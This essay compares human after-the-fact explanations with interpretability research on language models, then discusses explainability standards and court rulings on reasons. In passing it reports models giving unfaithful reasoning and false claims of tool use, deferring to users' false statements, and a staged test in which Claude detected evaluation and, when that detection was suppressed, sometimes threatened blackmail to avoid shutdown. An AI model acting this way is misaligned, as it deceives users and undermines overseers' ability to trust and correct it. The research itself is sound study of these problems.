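Psychologists who suspect that a cue on the screen changed someone's choice cannot have her choose again without the cue and with no memory of the first time. Researchers can do this with a language model. A language model is a program that reads text and calculates the probability of each possible next word or part of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, models learn their strategies from large amounts of training data, not from rules written by people, and developers mostly do not understand those strategies. But researchers can read every number in the calculation, change some of them, and run the rest again.

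Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They looked for "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. When the model named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas were active, although the question did not mention Texas. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated ones for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". They could therefore tell, without asking the model, that it had reached Austin at least partly by way of the concept of Texas.

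The method shows only part of what happens inside the model. The researchers trace the steps in a simplified stand-in for the model, then test their findings by altering the real model. They got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

### How a model added 36 and 59

In one of those cases, the model answered that 36 plus 59 is 95. The researchers found that it had used two routes at once. On one, it estimated that the answer was somewhere near 92. On the other, it used a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, these results gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

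The same table entry was active in other tasks, such as calculating the year a journal volume came out from its volume number and the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if it was using the table.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and added the tens. That is how schools teach addition, but the researchers saw no sign of carrying. When they traced the answer in this longer exchange, they found the same two routes. The model's explanation was apparently wrong except in saying that 6 and 9 had determined the last digit.

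Lindsey and colleagues attribute the gap to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal steps produced the right next word. Its explanations therefore didn't have to match how it adds. A child usually learns how to carry and how to describe carrying in the same lesson, so her description will probably be true.

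This is close to what Nisbett and Wilson believed about people. The model's explanation fits a general belief about how people add, and would have been the same however the model had added. But the researchers traced how the model produced "95", not how it produced the explanation, so their account of why the two don't match is a reasonable inference, not an observation. The question was also ambiguous. A teacher who asks a pupil "How did you get that?" wants her to show her working, and the school method is a good justification for the answer.

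The researchers would have had trouble catching this without looking inside the model. Ana's mistakes in mental arithmetic could reveal which method she used, but here both methods can lead to the same mistake. A person can get 85 by forgetting to carry or by making a rough estimate that is a few units too low.

### Reasons written before the answer

Models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This resembles thinking aloud. Each new word depends on the words before it, so the written steps can help produce the answer.

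Language models sometimes describe accurately how they reached an answer. When one model had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it would use the square root of 64, and researchers could see it doing so. But when the same model needed the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none and seems to have guessed.

In a third case, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. To a reader, it would appear to have found the cosine first and used it to get 4. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's steps changed to fit. A suggested answer did not affect the square root, which the model always got right.

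The researchers already suspected what they would find when they chose these examples, so the examples show that both kinds of written reasoning occur but not how often. Other experiments have planted an influence and checked whether the model mentions it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one from 2023 that resembles the stocking experiment. The prompt contained multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first, and models followed the pattern. In later tests, experimenters hid hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in their written reasoning in only a minority of cases.

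Leaving a hint out of an explanation is weaker evidence of ignorance than denying that the hint had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson asked the shoppers directly whether position had affected them, whereas these tests mostly check whether a model's explanation includes the hint unprompted.

### Models told that they chose the other answer

Wu, who swapped raters' choices between chatbot answers, also tried to mislead fifteen models about their choices. These were older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and current ones may behave differently. Each model picked the better answer in each of 200 pairs and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked what made that one stronger.

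Nine of the models went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 chose answer B, explaining that B tried to offer practical steps and that answer A was unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A for addressing the request directly and criticized B for going off on a confusing tangent.

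Catching the error does not require self-knowledge, because the model's earlier choice and reasons are still in the conversation. A participant in the card trick would have the same advantage if she had written down which face she picked and why. Wu therefore ran a second version in which the models first gave only the letter of their choice, without reasons. Four models accepted the false statement significantly more often in this version, and one showed the opposite pattern. Six detected it almost every time in both versions.

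Wu reports that removing the earlier reasoning increased blindness most in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu writes in the abstract that blindness surges from near zero to over 50%, which describes this model and not the fifteen as a group. Wu concludes that some models compare the false statement with their earlier reasoning, while others go back to the two answers.

Even in the second version, though, the model could still read the letter it had written. A person who praises the wrong photograph may have forgotten the right one, but a model that accepts "you preferred A" just after writing "B" may be deferring to the user. In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models Wu tested properly on this, the typical one gave in 91.4% of the time. Many of the same models had corrected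 the calm false statement, so how much they defer depends on how the user puts it.

Wu also reports that models were easier to mislead when their preference was weak. But Wu called a preference weak if human raters had favoured the other answer, which does not measure how close the choice was for the model.

A closer imitation of the card trick would be to change the letter in the conversation itself. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains that the text so far fully determines a standard model's internal state. If the researchers edited the text and ran the model on it again, no trace of the original choice would remain, which is more than the experimenters in Sweden could remove. The model could object only by working out that it would not have chosen that answer.

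### Reporting weights that nobody had stated

The studies so far had no numerical measure of why the models chose as they did. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues supplied one by giving models new preferences. Adam Morris, a co-author, also led the studies of homes and films, which used a similar method.

The researchers invented 100 decision makers, each facing one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a condo. The options differed in five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. If Macbeth's weight was −70 for ceiling height and 20 for size, he would usually choose a small condo with low ceilings over a large one with high ceilings. The researchers used the weighted sum of the attributes to determine 50 choices for each character, then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on these 5,000 examples, which never stated the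 weights.

They then had the models make new choices as each character and calculated the weights that best fitted those choices. Separately, they asked the models to consider a choice as Macbeth and report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights drawn at random and weights the model used | .84 | .87 |
| Weights the model reported and weights it used | .54 | .50 |
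| The same, after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| Weights reported by a model without the new preferences | .10 | −.01 |

The models' reports of the weights could not have come from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. The last row confirms this. Without training on the characters' choices, the same models' reports contained almost no information about the weights. The trained models could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices either, because the researchers asked for each choice and each report in a separate conversation. This rules out inference from behaviour more completely than any of the human studies did, since a person always remembers some of what she has just chosen.

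The improvement in the third row came from training the models on correct reports for half of the characters and testing them on the other half, so they couldn't have just memorised the answers. Training also improved reports about choices for new characters, for whom the models had learned no special preferences. The correlation for these rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. This second result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model asked what Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal chooses by common sense, and could also improve its report by applying common sense more carefully.

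Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with people, whose stated weights correlated about .80 with their fitted weights in the first homes study. But those people had not seen examples of correct reports, so the fairer comparison is with the models' correlations before they saw such examples, .54 and .50. The figures also measure slightly different things, because the human figure averages each person's separate correlation, while the models' figures pool the weights of all 100 characters.

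The people who made the choices also did better than observers who had seen all of those choices. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an outsider with access to the models' choices could estimate these weights too, since that is how the researchers measured them. The experiment shows that the models described their weights more accurately than someone who had seen none of their choices, but not that they did better than someone who had seen them.

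It is also unclear how the models arrived at their reports. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose low ceilings may, as a side effect, have trained it to say that it dislikes high ones. The model could then report its preference accurately without drawing on anything that happens while it chooses. The same doubt arose about the people who chose homes.

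### Comparing a model with another model

Binder and colleagues ran a version of the observer comparison in 2024. They trained one model to predict how it would respond in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model was better than the second at predicting the first model's behaviour, which suggests that the first model had information the records did not contain.

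The model may have had that information in a fairly trivial way. Suppose a model has to say whether the number it would give in answer to a question is odd or even. It can work out the answer internally, find that it is 7, and say "odd". Binder and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. People can do the same when they imagine the taste of two jams to predict which one they would choose. The prediction uses private information, but a person could get it right and still have no idea why she prefers that jam.

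Song and colleagues found no such advantage in a 2025 study of grammar. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, which measures how natural the sentence is for that model. The team asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with these probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. This resembles the result for the job applicant's file, where participants and outsiders gave much the same answers. Binder and colleagues had trained their models for the task, which may explain why their result differed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) notes that the failures occurred in some smaller models.

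Even an accurate self-report may rest on evidence anyone could observe. Users can set a model's "temperature", which controls how random its choice of words is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a claim that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But when researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was. It was apparently judging by how wild the sentence sounded, as any reader could. This fits Bem's self-perception theory, since the model had very little to go on besides its own behaviour.

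Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in a test that seemed to require introspection. Other researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by the activity each one produced inside a model, then asked the model to predict the group for new sentences. The model did well, but a simple classifier given only the words did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups in a way unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common answer.

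In other studies, models trained to describe internal activity described their own activity better than other models described it. Singh and colleagues think this follows from how models are built, because a model already works with its own internal patterns and another model would first have to learn to translate them. If they are right, a model can describe itself better than an outside model does even if it has no special ability to examine itself.

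### Concepts planted inside a model

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published in October 2025), Jack Lindsey put models into a particular state and asked them about it, rather than asking about a state they happened to be in. He told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought into their minds. On some trials he added the pattern of activity for a concept to the model's calculation, and on others he added nothing. He then asked the model what it noticed.

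For Lindsey, a model's description of its own state counts as introspection only if it is correct, depends causally on that state, and doesn't rely on the model reading its own output. The model must also register the state in some way before describing it, so it isn't introspection if a planted concept merely makes the model say the word.

Wu reports that even the best models succeeded about 20% of the time. The models seldom reported an injection when there had been none, so the successes were probably not lucky guesses. The prompt contained no clue to the planted concept, so this test provides stronger evidence of information from inside the model than the test with sentences does.

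It is less certain what the models had noticed. Singh and colleagues could not test the same Claude model, so they repeated the experiment with several models that anyone can download. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Two of the models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, detected real injections much as Claude had, but they also often reported an injection when the prompt alone had made them behave oddly. Even when Singh and colleagues offered "a manipulation of the text" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish an injection from the effect of a prompt.

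They conclude that these models may detect only that something is unusual. Lederman and Mahowald argue on different grounds that models can detect an injection but can't reliably identify what was injected, and often guess a common word. Similarly, a person can know that she is on edge without knowing whether the cause was coffee or a letter from the bank.

Singh and colleagues also require that a system represent its internal state as its own before they call its report introspection. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number became too large would be accurate, and its accuracy would depend on an internal state, but it would not meet this condition. The condition matters for deciding whether a model has a faculty for examining itself, but it matters less for telling report from reconstruction. A fuel gauge does not represent its state as its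 own, yet its reading depends on the fuel in the tank rather than on how far people usually drive.

Training can greatly improve detection. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which a model trained for the task detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers trained models to report low-level signals that arise inside them, and found that parts of the model that detect anomalies also helped produce these reports. Detecting anomalies may therefore be one component of a more specific ability. The paper takes no position on whether models have privileged access without such training, and suggests testing this by training a different model to predict the first one's answers.

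None of these tests requires a model to explain a decision. A model that can name a planted concept may still be unable to report accurately whether the concept affected its choice.

### Which states a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for the internal states that a model can talk about and then asked what else those states do. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the results. For each word in the vocabulary, they found the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts so that each pattern would reflect a general readiness to say the word, not the word's role in one sentence. They call the collection of these patterns the J-space.

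The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before Claude answered "soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude said that it had been thinking of rugby. This result alone is not very surprising, because the researchers had defined the patterns by their tendency to make the model say particular words. The same is true of an experiment in which they planted the pattern for "lightning" and Claude reported a thought about lightning. Lindsey's last requirement was meant to exclude successes in which the model merely turns an impulse to say a word into a report of a thought.

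Other results are harder to dismiss in this way. The researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. So the patterns that a model can put into words also help produce its answers. If Claude had said it thought of a spider before answering, its explanation would have been faithful on that point.

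However, these patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and was about as good as before at finding facts in a passage, but it almost entirely lost the ability to solve problems that need several steps.

In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in good Spanish. The information that guided its writing was separate from the information it used to answer questions about the language.

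Unlike P.S., Claude had no severed connection, but it could still use a fact in one task while getting it wrong in another. One guess, which researchers could check, is that the pathways a model uses to add 36 and 59 also lie largely outside the J-space. That would explain why the model described them wrongly.

The method can also be used to look for covert detection. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, but it did not do so. The patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything, and when the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. The model had apparently detected that the situation was staged, and this had affected its behaviour. Pupil measurements, by contrast, could show only that something had registered in people who said nothing about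 a swapped photograph.

Anthropic was studying its own models. Gurnee and colleagues describe their method as approximate. The method finds only concepts that the model's vocabulary can express in a single unit, so it could miss much of what a model can report. They have released their code, so others can look for the same patterns in models that anyone can download.

### Where the likeness to people holds and where it breaks

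Human and model explanations are most alike in what they get right. Both people and models can often name a thought that came before an answer, such as Texas or a spider, while misdescribing how that thought led to the answer. Both also tend to give a standard account of the process. But models learned to explain themselves largely from text that people wrote. If people often give textbook reasons for what they do, a model trained on their writing will do so too, whatever happens inside it. The resemblance therefore isn't independent evidence about how human explanations work.

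It also breaks down because there may have been no earlier decision to report. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". The user asks some other questions, then asks which number it chose. Suppose researchers repeat the game with identical text up to the final answer and let chance affect only that answer. The model may say 7 in one game and 4 in another. Its internal state was the same in both games until it began to answer, so it can't have chosen 7 beforehand in one and 4 in the other. Similarly, a model that explains an earlier choice may be producing a reason for the first time.

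Models may still settle on some things in advance. The pattern for "soccer" was there before Claude named the sport. But the researchers knew this because they had looked inside the model, and Claude's answer would not have established it. We would normally assume that something in Ana settled the matter when she signed for the flat, even if she later misdescribes it.

Researchers could also test a model in a way they can't test Ana, by returning it to the same state a hundred times and asking each time why it had chosen an answer. If it said in 60 cases that the answer was shorter and in 40 that it was more detailed, both features might have mattered, but no single reply would reliably show how much. If it gave the same reason every time, as the model that said it carried the 1 might well do, that would show only that the explanation was stable.

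Training a model's explanations directly may also change its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour. Patterns inside the model for words such as "honest" had become active in those situations, and removing them largely undid the improvement. Looking for reasons can also change people's preferences, as it did for the students who tasted jam. In both cases, asking for an explanation can make it true, so researchers who want to know why a model made an earlier choice have to examine the model as it was before that training.

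## What makes an explanation of a decision valid, for people and for machines

Suppose Ana applies for another flat, and the letting agency screens applicants with software trained on thousands of past tenancies. The software rejects her. When she asks why, the agency runs a second program to look for a simple explanation of the result, then tells her that her income is too low. Nobody at the agency knows whether her income caused the rejection. The manager says that a human letting agent would have been no more help, because he would have turned her down on instinct and then thought of a sensible reason.

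Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this kind of reply the equal opacity argument. As an argument for parity between people and machines, it runs as follows:

1. When people explain a decision, they look afterwards for concepts that plausibly account for it.
2. We accept such explanations from people.
3. A machine can explain its decisions in the same way.
4. We should hold people and machines to the same standard unless they differ in some way that matters.
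5. So we should accept such explanations from machines.

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton came close to this argument in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He pointed out that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another, and that if we can interpret people at all, we do it through what they say afterwards. Researchers could explain a complicated model in the same way without making it simpler or less accurate. But he also warned that developers who try to satisfy users might produce misleading but plausible explanations, as people already do in hiring and college admissions.

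*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli and colleagues, argues that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, since we explain each other's decisions by beliefs, desires and reasons, without examining anyone's brain. To make the comparison fair, Zerilli has since proposed, in a passage Peters quotes, that a machine's explanations should let us predict its decisions at least as well as people's explanations let us predict theirs.

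### Do people explain this way, and do we accept it?

In the card trick, some people clearly found their reasons after choosing, but the people who chose between homes knew fairly well how much weight they gave each attribute. So people often, but not always, explain themselves the way the parity argument assumes.

Peters points out that defenders of the argument tend to blur this difference. They conclude from evidence that people are frequently mistaken about their reasons that human decisions are never more transparent than a machine's. One of them, Cameron Buckner, argues partly from the card trick that an unbiased assessor would give people and neural networks similar scores. The card trick cannot support that conclusion, since people caught most of the swaps when the options were familiar brands of chocolate.

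If people often, but not always, reconstruct their reasons, the argument covers only the decisions where they would have done so. A letting agent who applied a written income limit would know exactly why he had turned Ana down. The manager would therefore have to show that his agents usually go by instinct, which would do little to defend the agency.

It is also unclear what it means to accept people's explanations. When Ana tells a friend that she wanted a short commute, he doesn't check, because nothing is at stake. When more is at stake, we often don't take the decider's word. Losing parties can appeal a judge's ruling, and researchers test employers for discrimination by sending them matching applications under different names. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, whom Peters discusses, argues that such institutions may make up for the limits of individual minds, and that they govern decisions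 made by people but not by machines.

We sometimes accept explanations without checking them, and we may be wrong to. Suppose the matching applications show that recruiters who cite "experience" are really responding to names. We could then treat people and machines equally by holding the recruiters to a higher standard. We could also do so by lowering the standard for machines, so wanting equal treatment isn't enough to decide between them.

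### Plausible explanations of a machine

If a person and a program each explain their own decision by picking the most plausible explanation, the person is more likely to be right. Our causal theories about people come from long experience with them, and people sometimes use those same theories to make their judgments, as the business students who had memorised the applicant's file apparently did. We have much less reason to trust these theories when we apply them to software. The language model that claimed to have carried the 1 relied on them and gave a plausible but wrong account of its own addition.

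In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a chatbot's explanation of its own answer is not really an explanation. When a user asks for one, the model runs again and produces more text. Unless the model has information about the calculation behind its first answer, the new text cannot reflect that calculation. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe. In one of his examples, New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real.

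The title of Sarkar's paper claims too much. GPT-4o's reports of the weights it used in its choices were partly accurate, so a model's explanation can contain information about how it chose. But a reader can't tell from a single explanation whether it does, so Sarkar's advice is still sensible. He suggests that chatbots say they cannot explain their own behaviour and then give arguments for and against their answer, which can help users think critically about it.

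In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen object to programs like the agency's second one. They call such explanations "insincere", according to Nicholson Price's review on Jotwell, where law professors recommend new scholarship. The program gives a possible reason for the original system's decision, which may not be the actual reason. People who receive it don't know what to change to get a different result. They may lose trust if they compare explanations and find that the program gave them different rules. Nobody can use the explanations to check the system for racism or sexism.

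Suppose, for example, that the agency's software rejects everyone from one postcode and accepts everyone else. Of 100 applicants, 40 live in that postcode, and 36 of them have low incomes. Of the other 60, only 6 have low incomes. The explanation "it rejects people with low incomes" correctly predicts the result for 90 of the 100 applicants: the 36 with low incomes inside the postcode and the 54 with higher incomes outside it. But if Ana is one of the 36, finds a better-paid job and applies again from the same postcode, the software will still reject her. Peters describes a similar case in which software that predicts reoffending uses ethnicity while the explanation cites age.

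A simple explanation of a complicated system can still be true. Peters quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the original model, so nobody would need the model. That is true of a complete description, but "The software rejected you because of your postcode" is true even though it leaves out nearly everything about how the software works. The agency could have found this out by resubmitting Ana's application with a different postcode.

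### Measuring the influence of a concept

Resubmitting an application with a different postcode can test whether the postcode affected the decision, because it is an entry on the form, but many concepts that people use in explanations are not entries that can be changed in this way. For example, a program that recognises zebras in photographs may rely on their stripes, but it receives only the colours of individual dots. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") to check whether a program uses such a concept. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) explains how it works.

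Researchers first collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped fabrics and fences, and pictures that don't. They run both sets through the network and record its activations, the numbers it calculates at some intermediate stage. Then they find the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept vector, c, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

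They then take many pictures of zebras and calculate, for each one, whether the program's score for "zebra" would rise if its activations moved very slightly in the direction c. The TCAV score is the fraction of the pictures for which it would:

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures for which g · c > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

Here g lists how fast the zebra score rises as each activation increases, and g · c means multiplying g and c entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose there are only two activations and c is (0.6, 0.8). If g is (2, −1) for one picture, the result is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive, so the picture counts. If g is (1, −1) for another, the result is −0.2, which is negative, so that picture doesn't count. If 85 out of 100 pictures count, the score is 0.85.

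A meaningless direction could produce a high score by chance. The researchers therefore repeat the procedure with random pictures in place of the striped ones, and conclude that stripes are related to the program's answer only if the score for stripes differs significantly from the scores for random pictures.

TCAV begins much as a human explanation does, with someone thinking of a plausible concept after the program has given its answer. But the researchers then measure whether the concept affects the answer. If the program ignored stripes, the score for stripes should look like the random scores, however obvious stripes seem as an explanation. The students who thought a passage had made a novel more moving had judged only that it was likely to do so. They couldn't make the passage slightly more vivid in their minds and measure how their feelings changed.

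Kim and colleagues also tested the method on a task where they had good evidence of the right answer. They used pictures of objects such as cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption naming the object, and trained some models to rely on the caption and others to rely on the object. To confirm what each model relied on, they removed the caption or the object and checked how well the model still did. Fifty people then tried to say what two of the models relied on. When they saw maps highlighting the most influential parts of each image, only 52% were right, about the same as guessing. With TCAV scores, they were almost always right.

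The scores count how many pictures a concept affects, so a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. If most of the striped examples also showed grass, the direction might partly represent grass, and calling it "stripes" would be another plausible guess. A concept can also be related to an answer without accounting for much of it. Yeh and colleagues describe a "completeness score" that measures how much of the model's accuracy one could recover from a set of concepts alone. If guessing is right 10% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time and predictions from the concepts are right 50% of the time, the score is (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.5.

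In their extreme example, a program looks at ten unrelated yes-or-no facts and accepts an application if an odd number of them are true. The ten facts together have a completeness score of 1, but any nine have a score of 0, because the tenth can always reverse the result. Someone could correctly name nine of the ten facts behind a decision and still predict it no better than chance.

### Is it unfair to ask more of machines?

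In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in some situations, and they apply this to automated transport. If a self-driving car brakes suddenly on an empty road, "it detected a pedestrian" may be enough explanation for the passenger. An engineer has to know what in the camera image caused the false detection, because every car running the same software may repeat it.

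The same reasoning applies to Ana's case. A prejudiced letting agent may treat a few hundred people unfairly, but software sold to agencies across the country can do the same to hundreds of thousands. Software is also much easier to test, because the agency can submit an application a thousand times with small changes, while a human agent would soon notice. Asking for such tests is not prejudice against machines, because the tests take little effort and can prevent a great deal of harm.

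Zerilli and colleagues could agree with most of this, since they object to demands made without good reason. They are right that a list of millions of calculations would not help Ana. If the software treats applicants more fairly than the agents it replaced, banning it for being opaque would leave applicants worse off.

### Reasons as commitments

A person who gives a reason may be doing more than describing what happened. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran argues that people often know what they think or intend by deciding it. If someone asks Ana whether she intends to stay in her flat, she usually thinks about whether to stay rather than looking for evidence about herself. Her answer is a decision as much as a report.

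Peters applies a related idea, called mindshaping, to explanations. When someone states a belief or a reason, she commits herself to thinking and acting in ways that fit it, and other people hold her to it. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, then hires someone with even less. Her colleagues will usually criticise her for being inconsistent, rather than conclude that experience matters to her only on some days. To avoid this, she may start paying attention to experience, so that her explanation becomes true of her later decisions even if it was false of the first.

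There is some evidence that stated reasons have this effect. Peters cites an experiment in which Strandberg and colleagues reversed people's answers to political questions. Many participants didn't notice, and the resulting change in their attitudes was still there a week later, especially if they had given reasons for the reversed answer. This supports his claim about later conduct, but it is worrying because the participants were acting in line with opinions the experimenters had chosen for them.

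Peters also argues that people seldom accuse each other of this kind of inconsistency, so their stated reasons must usually match their behaviour. This is weaker evidence, because most people see only one or two of a recruiter's decisions and would rarely notice if she were inconsistent.

In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman suggests another way an invented reason can be useful. Habits, instincts and social norms guide much of what people do without any reasoning, but they may contain good information. Suppose a man always crosses the road before a certain corner because his parents did. When asked why, he says that drivers can't see people there. This was never his reason, but it may well be true, and he can now use it to warn his children or plan a safer route to school. Cushman calls such a rationalisation a useful fiction, because it treats the habit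 as if it came from reasoning and so makes the habit's information available for later reasoning.

But the information in a habit can also be bad. A manager who feels uneasy around people with foreign accents may decide that they communicate poorly. He then has a respectable-sounding false belief as well as a prejudice.

Commitment does not reveal this sort of bias either. Suppose a recruiter considers 100 men and 100 women whose experience is equally borderline. She rejects 30 of the men and 60 of the women, and says each time that the applicant had too little experience. None of these decisions plainly contradicts her reason, because she can always judge a borderline case either way. She may sincerely believe that experience is all she cares about. Someone would have to compare the two groups to find the bias. If she had committed to rejecting everyone with less than three years' experience,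 a colleague could check each file against the rule.

The commitment comes too late to help someone she has already rejected. Peters accepts that people cannot change the cause of a past decision, and claims only that human explanations are sometimes more transparent than those of machines. He adds that an expert's unexplained hunch may have begun as explicit reasoning during training, though he admits that people absorb stereotypes in the same way.

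Unlike the recruiter, the programs Peters discusses have no effect on the systems they explain. What the agency's second program writes doesn't change whom the first one rejects. But this is because of how people built these programs, and it need not be true of every machine. When Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state certain ethical principles, its behaviour also improved. People can also make commitments about the software they use. If the agency tells Ana that it accepts anyone who earns three times the rent, she can hold the agency to that rule, and the agency can change the software if the software doesn't follow it. Peters excludes such combinations of people and machines from his argument.

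### What the explanation is for

Whether an explanation is good enough depends on what someone wants to do with it. Ana might ask the agency four different things.

| Purpose | Ana's question | What a valid answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | What led the software to reject me? | It names something that made a difference to the result |
| Justifying | Was it right to reject me? | It gives true and relevant grounds, whether or not they caused the result |
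| Predicting | Whom will it reject next? | It gives correct forecasts for new applicants |
| Contesting | What can I dispute or change? | It gives the grounds really used, in terms she can understand and check |

An answer can meet one of these standards and fail another. "It rejects people with low incomes" predicted the software's decisions well but named the wrong cause. It could also be a fair justification, if people with Ana's income do struggle to pay the rent. An accurate report that the software went by postcode would give the cause but would not justify the decision.

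Causes can be hard to establish even with full access to the software. Suppose it rejects anyone with a low income or the wrong postcode, and Ana has both. Changing only one of them makes no difference, so a tester who tried one change at a time would conclude that neither mattered. To give Ana useful advice, the agency has to tell her about both.

The parity argument is appealing largely because it switches between these purposes. We accept a person's reasons as a justification because we can judge for ourselves whether they are good ones. A doctor who prescribes a drug and explains how it helps the patient's symptoms has given a good justification, even if she prescribed it out of habit. That doesn't mean we should accept the same kind of answer when we want to know whether a doctor, or a program, treats women's pain less seriously than men's.

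### Reasons in court

Courts also distinguish these purposes, and sometimes reject plausible reasons because they come too late. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers of a utility company had bought shares in it while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, refused to let them exchange these for shares in the new company, because it thought the courts' existing principles forbade such purchases. The US Supreme Court found that they did not. The Commission's lawyers also defended the decision by citing its experience with reorganisations, but the Court would not consider this reason because the Commission had not relied on it when it decided.

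The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result but this time based it on its experience and the purposes of the law. In 1947 the Court upheld the decision. So the Court had insisted only that the agency itself adopt the reason, rather than leave its lawyers to supply one afterwards.

The *Chenery* rule does not require officials to have direct access to their own minds. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that courts should not question an official about how he reached his decision. An agency's written reasons might therefore satisfy the rule even if the officials who wrote them reconstructed them after the fact. In that respect the law treats the reasons as commitments. But judges don't ignore clear evidence that a reason is false. In 2019 the Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because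 the record showed that the stated reason was contrived.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The woman and the company disagreed about what this covered, and the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide.

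In February 2025 the Court ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A plausible account of how credit might be assessed would not be enough. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough either, because she could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her information had been different. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

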